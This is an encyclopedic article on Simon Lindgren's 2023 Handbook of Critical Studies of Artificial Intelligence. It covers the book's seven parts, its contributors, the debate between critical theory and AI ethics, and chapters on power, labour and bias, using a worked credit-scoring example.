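# Simon Lindgren's Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence (2023)

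## The book, its editor and its seven parts

The *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) collects 76 academic chapters on artificial intelligence (AI) as a social and political matter. The Swedish sociologist Simon Lindgren is its sole editor, and its publisher is Edward Elgar, an academic press in Cheltenham, England. The contributors write about who owns AI systems and profits from them, how states and companies use them to sort and watch people, and how the public picture of AI takes shape. *Book review of Lindgren, Simon (Ed., 2023)*, by the education scholar Rudolph (2024), quotes Lindgren's reason for the book from the introduction: "we need to push analyses of AI much further into critical territory".

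The hardback came out on 14 November 2023, according to the Norwegian bookseller Akademika. It has 940 pages and cost £310, a price for libraries more than for readers, though Rudolph found e-book versions from £48. A paperback followed on 28 January 2026, and BookCurl (2026) gives its list price as £59.95. Elgar aims the book at scholars and students of digital sociology and of science and technology studies (the social study of how science and technology come about), as well as at developers and policymakers.

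Lindgren is professor of sociology at Umeå University in northern Sweden. He directs DIGSUM, which the university's *Centre for Digital Social Research* page describes as a meeting place for all its social sciences, from law and economics to gender studies and social work. He is also editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, a quarterly without author fees that DIGSUM owns and publishes, according to the journal's *Journal Information* page. His earlier books, including *Digital Media & Society* (2017) and *Data Theory* (2020), are about online media and methods for studying them. On the university's *Simon Lindgren* page, he gives his subject as politics, power and resistance where society meets digital technology, and his methods as discourse analysis, computational text analysis and social network analysis. He is a critic of AI but uses some of its techniques in his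 research. For *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* (Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren, 2024), he and two colleagues trained machine-learning models on 300 research articles to map the field to which the Handbook belongs.

This book is easy to confuse with two others. The first is Lindgren's own *Critical Theory of AI*, which has eight chapters and a little over 200 pages. Polity published it on 27 October 2023, less than three weeks before the Handbook came out, but its imprint year is 2024, so scholars cite it as Lindgren (2024). The two books share a concern, stated in Polity's description of *Critical Theory of AI*, that social research on AI will be reduced to questions of ethics, responsibility and fairness, when these should be treated as matters of power. The second is *The Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education*, edited by Wayne Holmes and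 also published by Elgar. IRCAI (2026), a research centre under the auspices of UNESCO, announced that book's publication in July 2026.

### Critical theory and responsible AI

"Critical" in the title refers to critical theory, a tradition which the Frankfurt School began and which analyses social conditions in order to free people from domination. The Frankfurt School was a loose circle of philosophers and social scientists at the Institute for Social Research, founded in Frankfurt in 1923. The institute's director, Max Horkheimer, gave the tradition its usual definition in a 1937 essay, "Traditional and Critical Theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), traditional theorists take the existing social order as given and look for facts and law-like regularities in it, much as a physicist would. Horkheimer objected that such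 research, though not invalid, relies on established categories without examining where they come from, and so helps to keep existing power relations in place. A critical theorist also examines the social setting of the research itself, and wants the results to help people change their situation. Horkheimer called the goal "emancipation from slavery", meaning an end to every form of domination.

As a hypothetical example, a traditional study of software that ranks job applicants might measure how well the rankings predict later job performance. A critical study would examine who decided what counts as performance, and who gains when employers hire by that measure.

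The term is also used well beyond the Frankfurt School. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a broader sense that includes feminist, queer, critical race and decolonial theory, and a looser one that covers French thinkers such as Michel Foucault. All of these appear in the Handbook. Scott Timcke uses reification, a Marxist concept for the way relations between people come to look like relations between things. Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat write about decoloniality, the effort to undo ways of knowing and ruling inherited from colonialism. Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge use "governmentality", Foucault's word for governing people by steering their conduct. Authors with such different starting points may not agree on what domination is or how to end it.

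The Frankfurt School had much more to say about technology than its heirs have. Delanty and Harris (2021) trace this history in *Critical theory and the question of technology*. Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno saw modern technology as an expression of instrumental rationality, reasoning that finds efficient means and leaves the ends unexamined. Herbert Marcuse thought that habits of efficiency and standardisation could spread so far through a society that people lose the ability to imagine a different one. He opposed technocracy, the use of technology for domination, rather than technology itself, which he believed people could make humane and democratic. Jürgen Habermas disagreed with him in 1968. Habermas saw technology as a means of controlling nature, more or less neutral within that sphere, and thought the danger began when technical solutions replaced political decisions. After that the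 subject nearly vanished from the tradition. The main exception was the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who has combined Frankfurt ideas with science and technology studies since his *Critical Theory of Technology* of 1991, a project he looks back on in *Critical Constructivism*. Delanty and Harris wrote in 2021 that contemporary critical theory had "largely ignored technology", a gap that the Handbook does much to fill for AI.

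The book is also meant to go beyond responsible AI, the effort to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable through principles, design methods and rules. Responsible AI goes together with the wider debate of AI ethics, which Nyrup (2024), in *Eyeing up the master's tools*, describes as being about the effects of these technologies and how people should design, use and govern them. Much of the work is technical. Ericson and colleagues remark that attempts to remove bias from AI systems are "legion" at conferences such as FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). For example, a responsible AI researcher who finds that a police face-recognition system makes more errors on dark-skinned faces will try to equalize the error rates. Critical AI studies treats AI as a product and instrument of social power and questions the assumptions behind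 it, so a researcher in that field would also want to know why the police bought the system and what they do with it when it works perfectly.

According to Rudolph, Lindgren notes in his introduction that critical researchers may find "ethical" and "responsible" AI not critical enough. The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. In her Handbook chapter, *A critical approach to AI ethics*, the philosopher Rosalie Waelen (2023) points out that critical theorists and AI ethicists both want to find out what is wrong and how to put it right, so that AI "empowers rather than controls us". DIGSUM's research group on AI says it wants to make future systems more sensitive to the social settings where people use them, a goal few AI ethicists would reject.

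### The seven parts

Lindgren's introduction runs from page 1 to page 19. The other 75 chapters are divided into seven parts of very unequal size. The page counts below are approximate and are calculated from the starting pages in Akademika's contents list.

| Part | Subject | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | AI and critical theory: conceptual discussions | 15 | 178 |
| II | AI imaginaries and discourses | 9 | 103 |
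| III | The political economy of AI: datafication and surveillance | 8 | 89 |
| IV | AI transparency, ethics and regulation | 11 | 125 |
| V | AI bias, normativity and discrimination | 11 | 127 |
| VI | Politics and activism in AI | 5 | 62 |
| VII | AI and automation in society | 16 | 186 |

Part I is about which concepts from social theory help to explain AI and what they reveal. It includes chapters by Timcke's fellow theorists Birhane and Talat and by McKelvey and Roberge. In *The Danger of Smart Ideologies*, Bloom, a professor of management at the University of Essex, looks at how AI reproduces dominant ideologies. Lindgren and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum write against solutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems if it is built well enough.

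Part II turns from theory to how people talk about AI. An AI imaginary is a widely shared picture of what AI is and what future it will bring, and the nine chapters examine where such pictures come from and whom they serve. Kajava and Sawhney (2023), in *Language of algorithms*, take up the philosopher John Searle's distinction between behaviour, which anyone can observe, and action, which requires an agent with a will. On that view, writing that a machine "acts" credits it with an agency it lacks. Rudolph reports that they would drop "agency" and "autonomy" from discussions of AI altogether and direct attention to the people who build and run the systems. Andrea Ballatore and Simone Natale challenge the standard history of AI, in which hopeful "summers" alternate with disappointed "winters". They argue that doubt and controversy have accompanied the field continuously since the 1950s.

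Part III is about political economy, the study of who owns, produces and profits, and how this shapes society. "Datafication" in the part's title means turning people's conduct into data that companies and states can use. Pieter Verdegem explains what critical AI studies can learn from political economy, James Steinhoff examines the AI industry, and Chinasa Okolo covers the unequal distribution of AI development across the world.

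Part IV deals directly with responsible AI, in eleven chapters on whether ethical principles, transparency and law can restrain those who hold power over AI. Waelen's chapter opens it. Anaïs Resseguier then argues that ideals such as dignity and fairness keep their value, but that ethicists must start from the unequal world in which people try to apply them. Ashlin Lee and four co-authors explain why regulation is so hard to write.

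Part V is about discrimination, the subject most readers will expect from a critical book on AI. Its chapters cover how AI systems pick up a society's ideas of what is normal, and what happens to people who do not fit. As Rudolph sums up their shared premise, models absorb the values of the society that produces their data, then pass them on while obscuring their origin. Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano write on "algorithmic exclusion", Laila Brown on gender and race in virtual assistants, and Karin Danielsson and three colleagues on the clash between binary classification and fluid identities.

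Part VI covers how people argue over AI in public and how they might resist it or use it for other purposes. Niva Elkin-Koren and Maayan Perel write about AI that governs online speech, and Kalle Eriksson writes about the Swedish debate on automation. According to Rudolph's summary, Eriksson argues that critics must begin by giving up the idea that technical progress can't be stopped.

Part VII applies critical analysis to public administration, policing, courts, hospitals, schools, museums and social theory. Vanja Carlsson and two colleagues cover automated decisions in the public sector, and Benedetta Brevini examines the environmental harm AI causes. Jaana Parviainen studies care robots as "imaginary technologies", machines that people discuss and fund before they exist. According to the DIGIt0 project's *New Critical Studies of AI* page, this happens when scientists issue press releases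 about experiments, the news media recycle them, and the excitement attracts investment and research money. Mitsubishi's Wakamaru, one of the robots in Parviainen's chapter, reached the market but sold no units.

Parts I and VII, on theory and applications, make up 31 of the 75 chapters. The part on politics and activism has five, about 7 per cent of the pages, and no movement, trade union or campaign appears in their titles. Other parts also cover some politics, for instance in Guy Paltieli's chapter on democracy in part III and Megan LePere-Schloop and Sandy Zook's chapter on civil society, which closes part VII. Still, Horkheimer wanted theory to inform practical action, and the Handbook contains far more analysis of problems than guidance on how to act on them.

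### The contributors

The authors come from many disciplines, including sociology, media studies, philosophy, law and computer science. A few contributed to more than one chapter. Christian Katzenbach, for example, co-wrote three, two of them in the part on imaginaries.

The geographic range is much narrower. Rudolph counted 127 authors, 123 of them in Western countries, two in South Africa, one in Japan and one in India, and he raises this imbalance as a possible criticism. His "Western" category must include Israel, since the Open University of Israel lists the Handbook's eighth chapter, Eran Fisher's *AI, critical knowledge and subjectivity* (2023), in its research database.

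At least four contributors, counting Lindgren, work at Umeå University. Samuel Merrill and Kalle Eriksson appear on the staff list of its digital sociology group, and Markus Naarttijärvi, who wrote the chapter on the rule of law, is a professor of law there. Merrill has written several articles with Lindgren, and Naarttijärvi is a senior editor of Lindgren's journal, the Journal of Digital Social Research, according to its *Editorial Team* page. Lindgren seems to have found some of his authors among people he already worked with, as a sole editor with 75 further chapters to fill might well do. Another Nordic contribution, Parviainen's chapter, came out of a Finnish project.

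## Lindgren's definition of critical studies of AI, and the answer from AI ethics

In the introduction, Lindgren explains what the book's sociologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists are doing together. Rudolph quotes two passages from it. On the first page, Lindgren calls critical perspectives on AI "more urgent than ever". On page 4, he presents the book as part of a continuing debate over which questions critical researchers should ask about AI and which concepts would help to answer them. He therefore describes the field by its questions and concepts and leaves its methods open.

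### The argument of the introduction

According to Rudolph, one of Lindgren's starting points is Kate Crawford's claim in *Atlas of AI* (2021) that "AI is neither artificial nor intelligent". Crawford means that AI systems consist of minerals, electricity, data centres and much human labour, and that they can discern nothing without enormous amounts of training. The "nor intelligent" half was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, when AI systems do a lot of work that anyone would call intelligent if a person did it. Lindgren also takes from Crawford the remark that "AI is politics by other means". This doesn't depend on how intelligent the systems are, since a lender or a police force gains more power over people from a system that works than from one that fails.

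In phrases that Rudolph quotes from page 17, Lindgren also calls the term AI an "empty signifier" and "the subject of evolving wars of definitions". "Empty signifier" is the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word so open in meaning that rival groups give it their own meanings and compete over it, as they do with "freedom". Suppose a minister promises that AI will save the health service. A software vendor may take this to mean an order for diagnostic tools, a hospital manager permission to cut clerical staff, and a patient shorter waits. Because nobody has specified what the policy is, all three can support it.

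In some settings, the term "AI" has a fairly settled meaning. In Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, an interviewee defines AI as a research field dating from the mid-1950s and as a set of techniques, such as neural networks and backpropagation (a procedure for adjusting a network after its errors). Lindgren could accept this definition without giving up his point, because a company that advertises "AI" benefits from the engineers' credibility without having to keep to their definition.

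*Algorithmic capitalism* (2023), a review of Lindgren's *Critical Theory of AI*, remarks that people who ask what AI is usually hear either how the technology works or what it can do. Lindgren instead calls AI a "ubiquitous apparatus" that is "entangled with human experience". Apparatus is Foucault's term for a network of techniques, institutions, rules and ideas that together exercise power. The apparatus of a prison would include the building, the criminal law, the files on the prisoners and the idea that punishment can reform prisoners. For AI, it would include the model, the companies that sell the data, the contracts under which a city buys the system, and the belief that computed decisions are neutral. Lindgren adds that AI is part of the "technological unconscious", meaning roughly that it shapes daily life without people noticing. In her chapter on the environment, Brevini gives the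 examples of traffic cameras, face recognition at airports and apps that suggest the next music video.

In Rudolph's paraphrase, AI is also a mythology, which people have to keep up. Lindgren writes that they have "constantly repeated and performed" it in marketing, at conferences, in business manifestos and in the media. "Performed" implies that the talk itself has effects, as it did on funding for Parviainen's care robots. According to the DIGIt0 project, Parviainen concludes that speculation about a coming technology can count as misinformation if the public takes it as a description of the present, and that scientists and journalists do not fully see their part in spreading it. Lindgren's introduction also quotes the media scholar Amanda Lagerkvist, who wrote in 2020 that AI was "eclipsing all other possible prospects" of the future.

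A researcher therefore cannot take the label or the systems at face value, and has to ask whose interests they serve. In Rudolph's summary, Lindgren wants critical researchers to study the social, political and economic conditions around the technology, as well as its effects on those conditions. However, some steps in the argument are weaker than others. A vague word and a lot of hype do not show that anyone dominates anyone else. The argument depends mostly on the idea of an apparatus, and a researcher needs evidence about particular institutions to support that idea.

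### A credit score, studied twice

In *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lindgren and Holmström named credit scoring among the areas that critical social researchers should monitor.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and 1,000 people apply from each of two districts. In the richer district 900 of them would repay, and the model refuses 90 of these, or 10 per cent. In the poorer district 800 would repay, and the model refuses 160, or 20 per cent. A responsible-AI researcher would see unequal error rates and look for a remedy, perhaps a lower cut-off score for the poorer district. If that brings the rate there down to 10 per cent, 80 more creditworthy people get loans, probably at the price of some extra defaults. The researcher might also press the bank to explain its refusals and to hear appeals. (Outside a made-up example she would have to estimate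 these figures, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.)

A critical researcher would start with the numbers that her colleague took as given and ask why twice as many applicants in the poorer district fail to repay. Low and irregular wages may be part of the reason, and so may the higher interest that banks charged there in the past. If the interest did contribute, the banks' own lending helped produce the data that now count against the borrowers. She would ask who decided that the model should predict the bank's losses and not the harm to people who take on loans they can't afford. She would also find out whether landlords and employers buy the same scores, and what the bank gains by telling customers that "AI" made the decision. Much of her evidence would come from contracts, interviews and the history of lending in the district.

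The first researcher may call the model fair once the error rates match, while the second still regards it as a way of charging people for being poor.

In practice, the border between critical studies and AI ethics is less clear. The Theory of Interrogative Reasoning, a proposal for engineers published by the Social Science Research Council, starts from the premise that accuracy is not the core problem in fields such as credit risk. Before training a model, a team would have to write down who benefits from the optimization and who bears most of the risk. This would make a critical researcher's questions part of the design procedure, but an engineer who writes down an uncomfortable answer may still have no power to stop the project.

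### The 2020 research agenda

Lindgren had worked out much of this three years before the Handbook, in an article he wrote with Jonny Holmström, a colleague at Umeå, to introduce a special issue of the *Journal of Digital Social Research*. They complained that most of the people who study AI are the scientists who build it, who therefore ask whether it is "adequate, efficient, responsible, and so on". Responsibility appears in that list as one more specification for the product to meet. Social scientists, they wrote, should move "far past issues of mere usability, fairness, and responsibility".

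Lindgren and Holmström proposed four building blocks:

- **Humans and machines in context.** People now communicate with AI systems in everyday settings, and researchers need a single theoretical framework for both kinds of communication.
- **AI agents as social actors.** Here they draw on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats people and objects as participants in the same networks. Its best-known figure, Bruno Latour, wrote of "delegation": engineers hand a task to a device, and the device then shapes what people do. A speed bump does the work of a traffic officer in this way.
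- **AI as a social construction.** The assumptions, metaphors and stories that people attach to a technology influence how they use it, and hence what it does to society.
- **AI, datafication and research methods.** Social scientists must think about how large data sets change their own work, and should combine computation with interpretation.

The idea of AI as a social construction returns in the Handbook's accounts of AI as an empty signifier and as a mythology. Lagerkvist's line about the future comes from an article in the same special issue as Lindgren and Holmström's 2020 article. The idea of AI agents as social actors fits less well with the later work. Lindgren and Holmström wanted researchers to see human and technological actors as social actors "on equal terms", whereas Kajava and Sawhney, in the Handbook, would stop crediting machines with agency. Lindgren and Holmström partly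 answer this objection when they say that AI embodies its makers' values and so depends on humans. But if a credit model and a loan officer are actors on equal terms, it becomes harder to say who has power over whom, which is what a critical study should establish.

Lindgren and Holmström accept that research on oppression can help developers improve their systems, but they think it is more important for social scientists to analyse society, and they say that such knowledge "has a value in itself". Horkheimer wanted theory to help people change their situation, and would have found this aim too modest.

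### Chapter 14 against solutionism

Lindgren gave a talk with the same title as his chapter with Virginia Dignum, and Umeå University's notice for the talk, *Beyond AI Solutionism*, summarizes the argument. Lindgren objects to two assumptions that many people make. One is that the wide adoption of AI is inevitable, which is a form of what social scientists call technological determinism. The other, mostly unstated, is that AI can solve anything "if only we take care of the potential side effects".

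The remark about side effects applies directly to responsible AI. Someone who corrects bias in a credit model and then approves it has fixed a side effect, which may strengthen the case for using such models at all. Lindgren lists "unfair credit checks" alongside racism and sexism as problems for which even well-built AI is not a catch-all solution.

The argument is hard to disagree with when stated so generally, since few AI researchers would claim in print that software can end racism. Its force depends on whether people act as if software could, for instance when a government responds to discrimination in lending by paying for a fairness tool without changing lending law. The argument also doesn't rule out partial remedies, since the 80 extra borrowers in the example are probably better off with the correction.

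Dignum is a surprising co-author for an attack on this way of thinking, because she is a leading advocate of responsible AI. In the newsletter *AI Matters*, she argued that well-designed regulation can enhance innovation, and that AI developers need to take account of differences in culture, education and language. These views imply that design and law can make AI better. Her co-authorship suggests that Lindgren objects to responsible AI only when it is treated as a complete answer.

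The chapter's subtitle calls for "a multi-disciplinary approach", which could mean anything from holding joint seminars to letting one discipline block another's project. In *On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines*, Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2024) recommend "agonistic-antagonistic" research, which departs from the usual effort to build bridges between disciplines. Two of them, Andre Holzapfel and Jason Tucker, also wrote for the Handbook. In such research, a sociologist on a credit-scoring project might challenge the engineers' definition of a good borrower, or argue that the bank should not build the model. Lindgren's more recent appearances sound friendlier. Umeå University's *TAIGA Seminar on Critical Theory and AI with Simon Lindgren* (2025), for example, was for researchers "trying to find shared concepts, questions, and approaches".

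### Whether ethics can be critical

The Handbook's contributors disagree about what critical researchers should do with AI ethics. Caroline Bassett and Ben Roberts, in their chapter on the recurring debates about automation, say that critical studies begin where normative models of responsible AI end. Such models state how AI ought to be. In the interview *Automation Anxiety*, Bassett gives a reason for impatience, saying that people are so dazzled by new technology that they ignore questions of justice and equality "until it's too late".

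Waelen sees no such border. She thinks that AI ethics already resembles a critical theory but lacks an account of power and an account of autonomy. Ethicists need the first to identify and understand what an AI system does to people, and the second to judge those effects and say what should change. Both are necessary because power is not always bad. A bank also exercises power over an applicant when it refuses her a loan that would ruin her. A critic of the scoring system in the example therefore has to explain why its use of power is wrong, perhaps because applicants cannot understand the score, contest it or influence the rules behind it.

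This is a good objection to Bassett and Roberts. "Domination" is itself a moral word, so a researcher who uses it is still dealing with normative questions. Their remark works better as a criticism of lists of principles and design checklists. Waelen's solution also has a difficulty, since she has to defend autonomy as the right standard. Critics who start from decolonial theory may suspect that this standard comes from the European tradition they want to question.

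The subtitle of chapter 35, "lifting the veil of ignorance in AI ethics", refers to John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own place in society. Resseguier, in *Power and inequalities* (2023), wants ethicists to look at people's places in society. She takes up the criticism that AI ethics has been ineffective, and blames mainstream ethics for systematically neglecting power and inequality. In her account, ethics can limit abuses of power, or "power over", by working as soft law, meaning rules without the full force of legislation. It can also promote "power to", people's capacity to act, which takes constant attention more than rules.

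Resseguier recommends limiting abuses through institutions that can enforce compliance, such as the research ethics process. This proposal is more concrete than most in the debate, but it may not work well outside academia. Ethics committees have influence over academics because universities and funders require their approval. A bank that buys a scoring model from a supplier needs no comparable approval unless legislators require it.

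In chapter 47, Albert and Delano call much of the research in AI ethics "shallow and unspecific", as Rudolph quotes them. The Mozilla Foundation's *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* provides some systematic evidence. It reviews how recent papers on AI ethics deal with fairness and justice where power is unequal. The reviewers found the aims of most conference papers commendable but their treatment of AI's harm to marginalised groups shallow. Two of the reviewers, Birhane and Johnathan Flowers, also wrote chapters for the Handbook, so they are not neutral outsiders. The review's categories also help Waelen's case, because the reviewers treat work from critical studies of data and algorithms as already part of AI ethics, alongside work based on Western philosophy and work based on mathematics and statistics.

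Lindgren may be closer to Waelen than to Bassett and Roberts. Rudolph reports Lindgren's remark that critical researchers may find ethical AI insufficiently critical, then adds that critical theory faces a significant challenge in improving AI ethics as well as criticising it. The wording leaves unclear whether the second point is Lindgren's or Rudolph's. The publisher's description of Lindgren's *Critical Theory of AI* also suggests he is closer to Waelen, with its concession that ethics, responsibility and fairness "are important issues".

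Some ethicists have since moved closer to the critics' views. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2025) asks his colleagues to look beyond technical fixes and demand democratic regulation. Mühlhoff also wants AI ethics to form an alliance with critical theories, including Black feminism, postcolonial studies and disability studies. If many ethicists take this advice, "critical" and "ethical" will no longer refer to separate groups of researchers.

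### A method, a subject or a political stance

Lindgren's definition does not distinguish critical studies of AI by method or subject. The Handbook accommodates ethnography, philosophy and computational text analysis, and Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) are among those who criticize the field's methods. Responsible-AI researchers study the same banks and police forces as critical scholars do.

Lindgren's study with Petter Ericson and Roel Dobbe gives the clearest evidence of what Lindgren counts as critical research, because the three had to turn the idea into a search rule. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, for items whose title, abstract or keywords contained "critical AI studies", or an AI term together with a word such as "queer", "feminist", "decolonial" or "capitalism". In June 2023 the search returned 1,212 items. The team, mainly Ericson, then sorted them by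 hand and kept 380, of which 300 were available in full and in English. They kept articles that engaged critically with the practice of AI, drew on writers such as Marx or Foucault, or dealt with AI's impact on society. They excluded purely technical articles and those whose authors only used AI as a tool.

This rule selects papers by both subject and political vocabulary. It would have excluded a careful study of discrimination in lending before the sorting stage if its author had used none of the listed words. Ericson and colleagues admit to "potential circularity", but reply that they wanted to measure how much and in what way critical scholars discuss class and capitalism, not to prove that they do. That is a fair defence of their study, but the boundary of the field is still one they chose. They also borrow six criteria of critical analysis from the media theorist Christian Fuchs, including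 ideology critique and the critique of domination. The first is "critical ethics", which is awkward for anyone who thinks critical studies are separate from ethics.

No finding could refute the part of the definition that says "AI is politics by other means", because it is a decision about how to look at AI. Other parts can be tested. If a survey found that ministers, vendors and trade unions largely agree on what "AI" means, that would be evidence against calling the term an empty signifier.

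The way critics interpret particular cases is more worrying. A critic can call the bank's model an overhyped product that harms the poor if it makes many mistakes, and an efficient instrument of control if it makes few. A researcher who would claim that either result shows domination has not tested that claim. She could avoid this by saying in advance what would change her mind, such as evidence that borrowers in the poorer district ended up with lighter debts and more say over the bank's rules.

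Lindgren and Holmström provide an accidental example. They open with Langdon Winner's famous story about the New York planner Robert Moses, whose low bridges supposedly kept buses, and with them poor and Black passengers, off the parkways. Their sources for it include a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, whose title places the story among the "urban legends" of science and technology studies. Anyone who wants to use the bridges as proof that technology is political has to check bridge heights and timetables to find out whether the buses got through.

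## Power, labour, bias and governance in the chapters

The Handbook's chapters differ in how far they test claims about power against cases. Some draw on sentence-by-sentence analysis of policy reports or on requests to see company files, while others rely almost entirely on theory.

### Power

Peter Bloom, one of the theorists, begins with the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which sorted systems into four levels of risk, and with the guides to "managing" bias that consultants and public agencies were publishing at about the same time. He finds it paradoxical that these efforts to protect people from AI also protect AI from people, whose prejudices get into the data and spoil the results. He accepts that the prejudices do harm, and cites reports that health-care algorithms in US hospitals had discriminated against millions of Black people. But he objects that a system free of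 racism and sexism could still carry a neoliberal bias, the assumption that a good person or a good society is an efficient and productive one.

He calls this "smart hegemony". Hegemony, a term he takes from Laclau and the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, is power that works through ideas most people accept as common sense. Suppose a company's software ranks its call-centre staff by the number of calls they finish. A manager who said that good workers are fast workers would have to defend that opinion, but the ranking looks like a measurement. The staff may therefore compete for a higher place without ever questioning whether the number of calls is a good measure of their work.

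Bloom's remedy is more AI of a different kind. "Counter-hegemonic intelligence" would use machine learning to identify the ideological assumptions behind decisions, such as the belief that economic development depends on competition and entrepreneurship. "Antagonistic machines" would help people imagine and build alternatives. Bloom suggests adapting digital twins, the computer models engineers use to simulate real systems, to show how a differently organised society might work. He also proposes chatbots that advise organisers on cooperative ownership or degrowth.

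Bloom says all this is technically possible, but he describes no working example. Another problem is that someone has to decide what the system should count as ideology. If its designers label faith in competition as a bias and faith in cooperatives as insight, the system will reproduce their politics while appearing scientific, which is what he objects to in existing AI. The chatbots avoid this problem because their designers can say openly that they are meant to advise on cooperatives.

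Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat are just as suspicious of machine learning, but they do have a working example. In *It's incomprehensible* (2023), they argue that machine learning and decolonization are "inherently in tension", because a machine-learning system extracts what thousands of cases have in common and drops the details and histories that decolonization depends on. They trace machine learning back to statistics and to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Even so, they think people can resolve the tension by placing the technology within a community whose members can fill in the missing detail.

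Their example is a speech-recognition project for te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes Te Hiku Media, which pioneered much of the speech technology for the language, as a charitable organisation that belongs to Māori and serves them. According to Rudolph's summary of the chapter, some 2,500 people made 200,000 recordings with matching text in ten days, 310 hours in all. The resulting model was 86 per cent accurate. If the figure refers to words, the model got about one word in seven wrong, which is good enough for searching a broadcast archive but not for producing a transcript without corrections. Most Māori speakers also speak English fluently, so a system that transcribes their everyday speech live has to detect which language they are using, and developers need recordings labelled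 word by word to train it to do so.

The Te Hiku model abstracts from its speakers' voices just as a commercial one would, but these speakers wanted the model and supplied the data to keep their endangered language alive. This is evidence against the view that machine learning serves domination by its nature. Timcke, in chapter 28, quotes Marcuse's claim that domination extends itself "not only through technology but as technology", which, taken by itself, leaves little room for such a project. Simona Chiodo, in chapter 6, describes AI as omnipresent, omniscient, omnipotent and inscrutable. The Te Hiku model is far from omniscient, since it gets one word in seven wrong, and its users can hear its mistakes.

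Te Hiku is also an easy case because the participants agreed on the goal and a wrong word does little damage. Birhane and Talat's solution would be harder to apply to software that decides who gets a welfare payment, because the claimants and the officials who want to cut spending are not a single community with a shared goal.

The argument about language has continued since the Handbook came out. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, describe persistent failures on Indigenous and non-standard speech as "implicit linguistic policies" that reproduce colonial hierarchies. For instance, a company that reports one average error rate for all its users has little reason to fix errors in a language with few speakers. If a clinic uses that company's software to answer its phone, the choice to report an average affects who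 can reach a doctor.

### Labour

Caroline Bassett and Ben Roberts write about why people keep having the same argument over machines and jobs. Roberts and Crogan (2019) note in *Editorial* that writers usually credit the word "automation" to Delmar Harder, a vice-president of Ford, in 1948. Over the next two decades it replaced "mechanisation" as the focus of both fears and utopian hopes about machines taking over human work.

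An earlier article, *Automation Now and Then* (Bassett and Roberts, 2019), compares the debates of the 1950s and 1960s with those of the 2010s. It uses the media scholar Erkki Huhtamo's concept of the topos, a stock theme that people revive in new circumstances. Hopes recur as well as fears, and one of the article's examples is *Inventing the Future* by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, left-wing authors who see automation as a way beyond capitalism. Bassett's *The first time as argument* discusses an early conference on "cybernation", or automation under computer control, where trade unionists, civil rights campaigners and industrialists argued over who would benefit and when. The question of timing is easy to forget, but even if automation makes everyone richer in twenty years, that is little help to a typist who loses her job this spring.

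A history of this kind can explain why the arguments sound familiar, but it can't show whether the present fear is justified. People who predicted mass unemployment in 1964 may just have been too early. Bassett and Roberts's evidence is about debates, and finding out what is happening to jobs requires figures on employment and wages.

James Steinhoff's chapter, "The industry of automating automation", is about the people who build AI and continues research he began in his doctoral thesis. In *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, Steinhoff (2019) used interviews with workers and managers in the AI industry to test a theory associated with the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri. The theory holds that people whose work consists of knowledge and communication are becoming independent of the companies that employ them. If it applies to anyone, it should apply to machine-learning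 engineers, because they are scarce and well paid. Steinhoff concluded that their employers still control their work and are increasingly automating it.

Steinhoff's main example is automated machine learning, or AutoML, which he discusses in DigiLabour's *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*. Data scientists traditionally build a predictive model by trying several kinds of model, adjusting the settings of each, comparing their errors on data set aside for testing, and keeping the best. AutoML software runs that search by itself. According to New Books Network's page *James Steinhoff, "Automation and Autonomy"*, his 2021 book sets this in a longer history, in which AI went from a fringe interest of a few scientists in the 1950s to the centre of the digital economy fifty years later.

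A Marxist would expect AutoML, because employers have a strong reason to replace expensive labour. However, automating one task does not prove that workers have lost power. A data scientist who no longer tunes settings may spend that time choosing the problem, which gives her more influence over the result. To find out whether workers have gained or lost power, a researcher would have to track pay, hiring and freedom to make decisions in the same firms over several years.

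Laila Brown writes about virtual assistants, products that do the work of a secretary or servant. According to Rudolph, Brown argues that giving an assistant no apparent race is not neutral, because designers who do so ignore non-white identities and cater to what they assume white users prefer. This alienates users of colour and makes racial difference more noticeable. Brown also thinks that such products create "the false possibility" of a fair world without work, letting people enjoy the idea of effortless help without dealing with the divisions of race and gender in existing labour. This argument challenges the kind of hope Srnicek and Williams hold, since a society could automate its office work and still leave the cleaning to the same underpaid women.

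Brown's first point, an objection to leaving race out of machines, is harder to turn into advice for designers. Bloom quotes the literary scholar Gregory Hampton, who asks why a machine built for dull chores needs a race and a gender at all, and suspects that people are creating a socially acceptable slave. If a company gave its assistant a recognizably Black voice, it would address Brown's objection but do what Hampton criticizes.

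### Bias

Kendra Albert, a lawyer, and Maggie Delano, an engineer, argue in *Algorithmic Exclusion* (2022) that "exclusion" often describes how systems treat marginalised people more accurately than "bias" does. They use the term for cases where a designer leaves a group out of a system's development, on purpose or by accident. For example, a bathroom scale that estimates body fat often requires the user to enter "male" or "female". The manufacturer could report equal accuracy for both sexes and pass a test for bias, while a non-binary user would still have no correct option.

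Albert and Delano reject including everyone as a general remedy. If police face recognition became better at identifying transgender people, for example, the police would find it easier to track a group that may have good reasons to avoid them. A responsible-AI researcher can accept this argument about police face recognition and still want inclusion in medicine, where poor data on a group can lead to wrong diagnoses.

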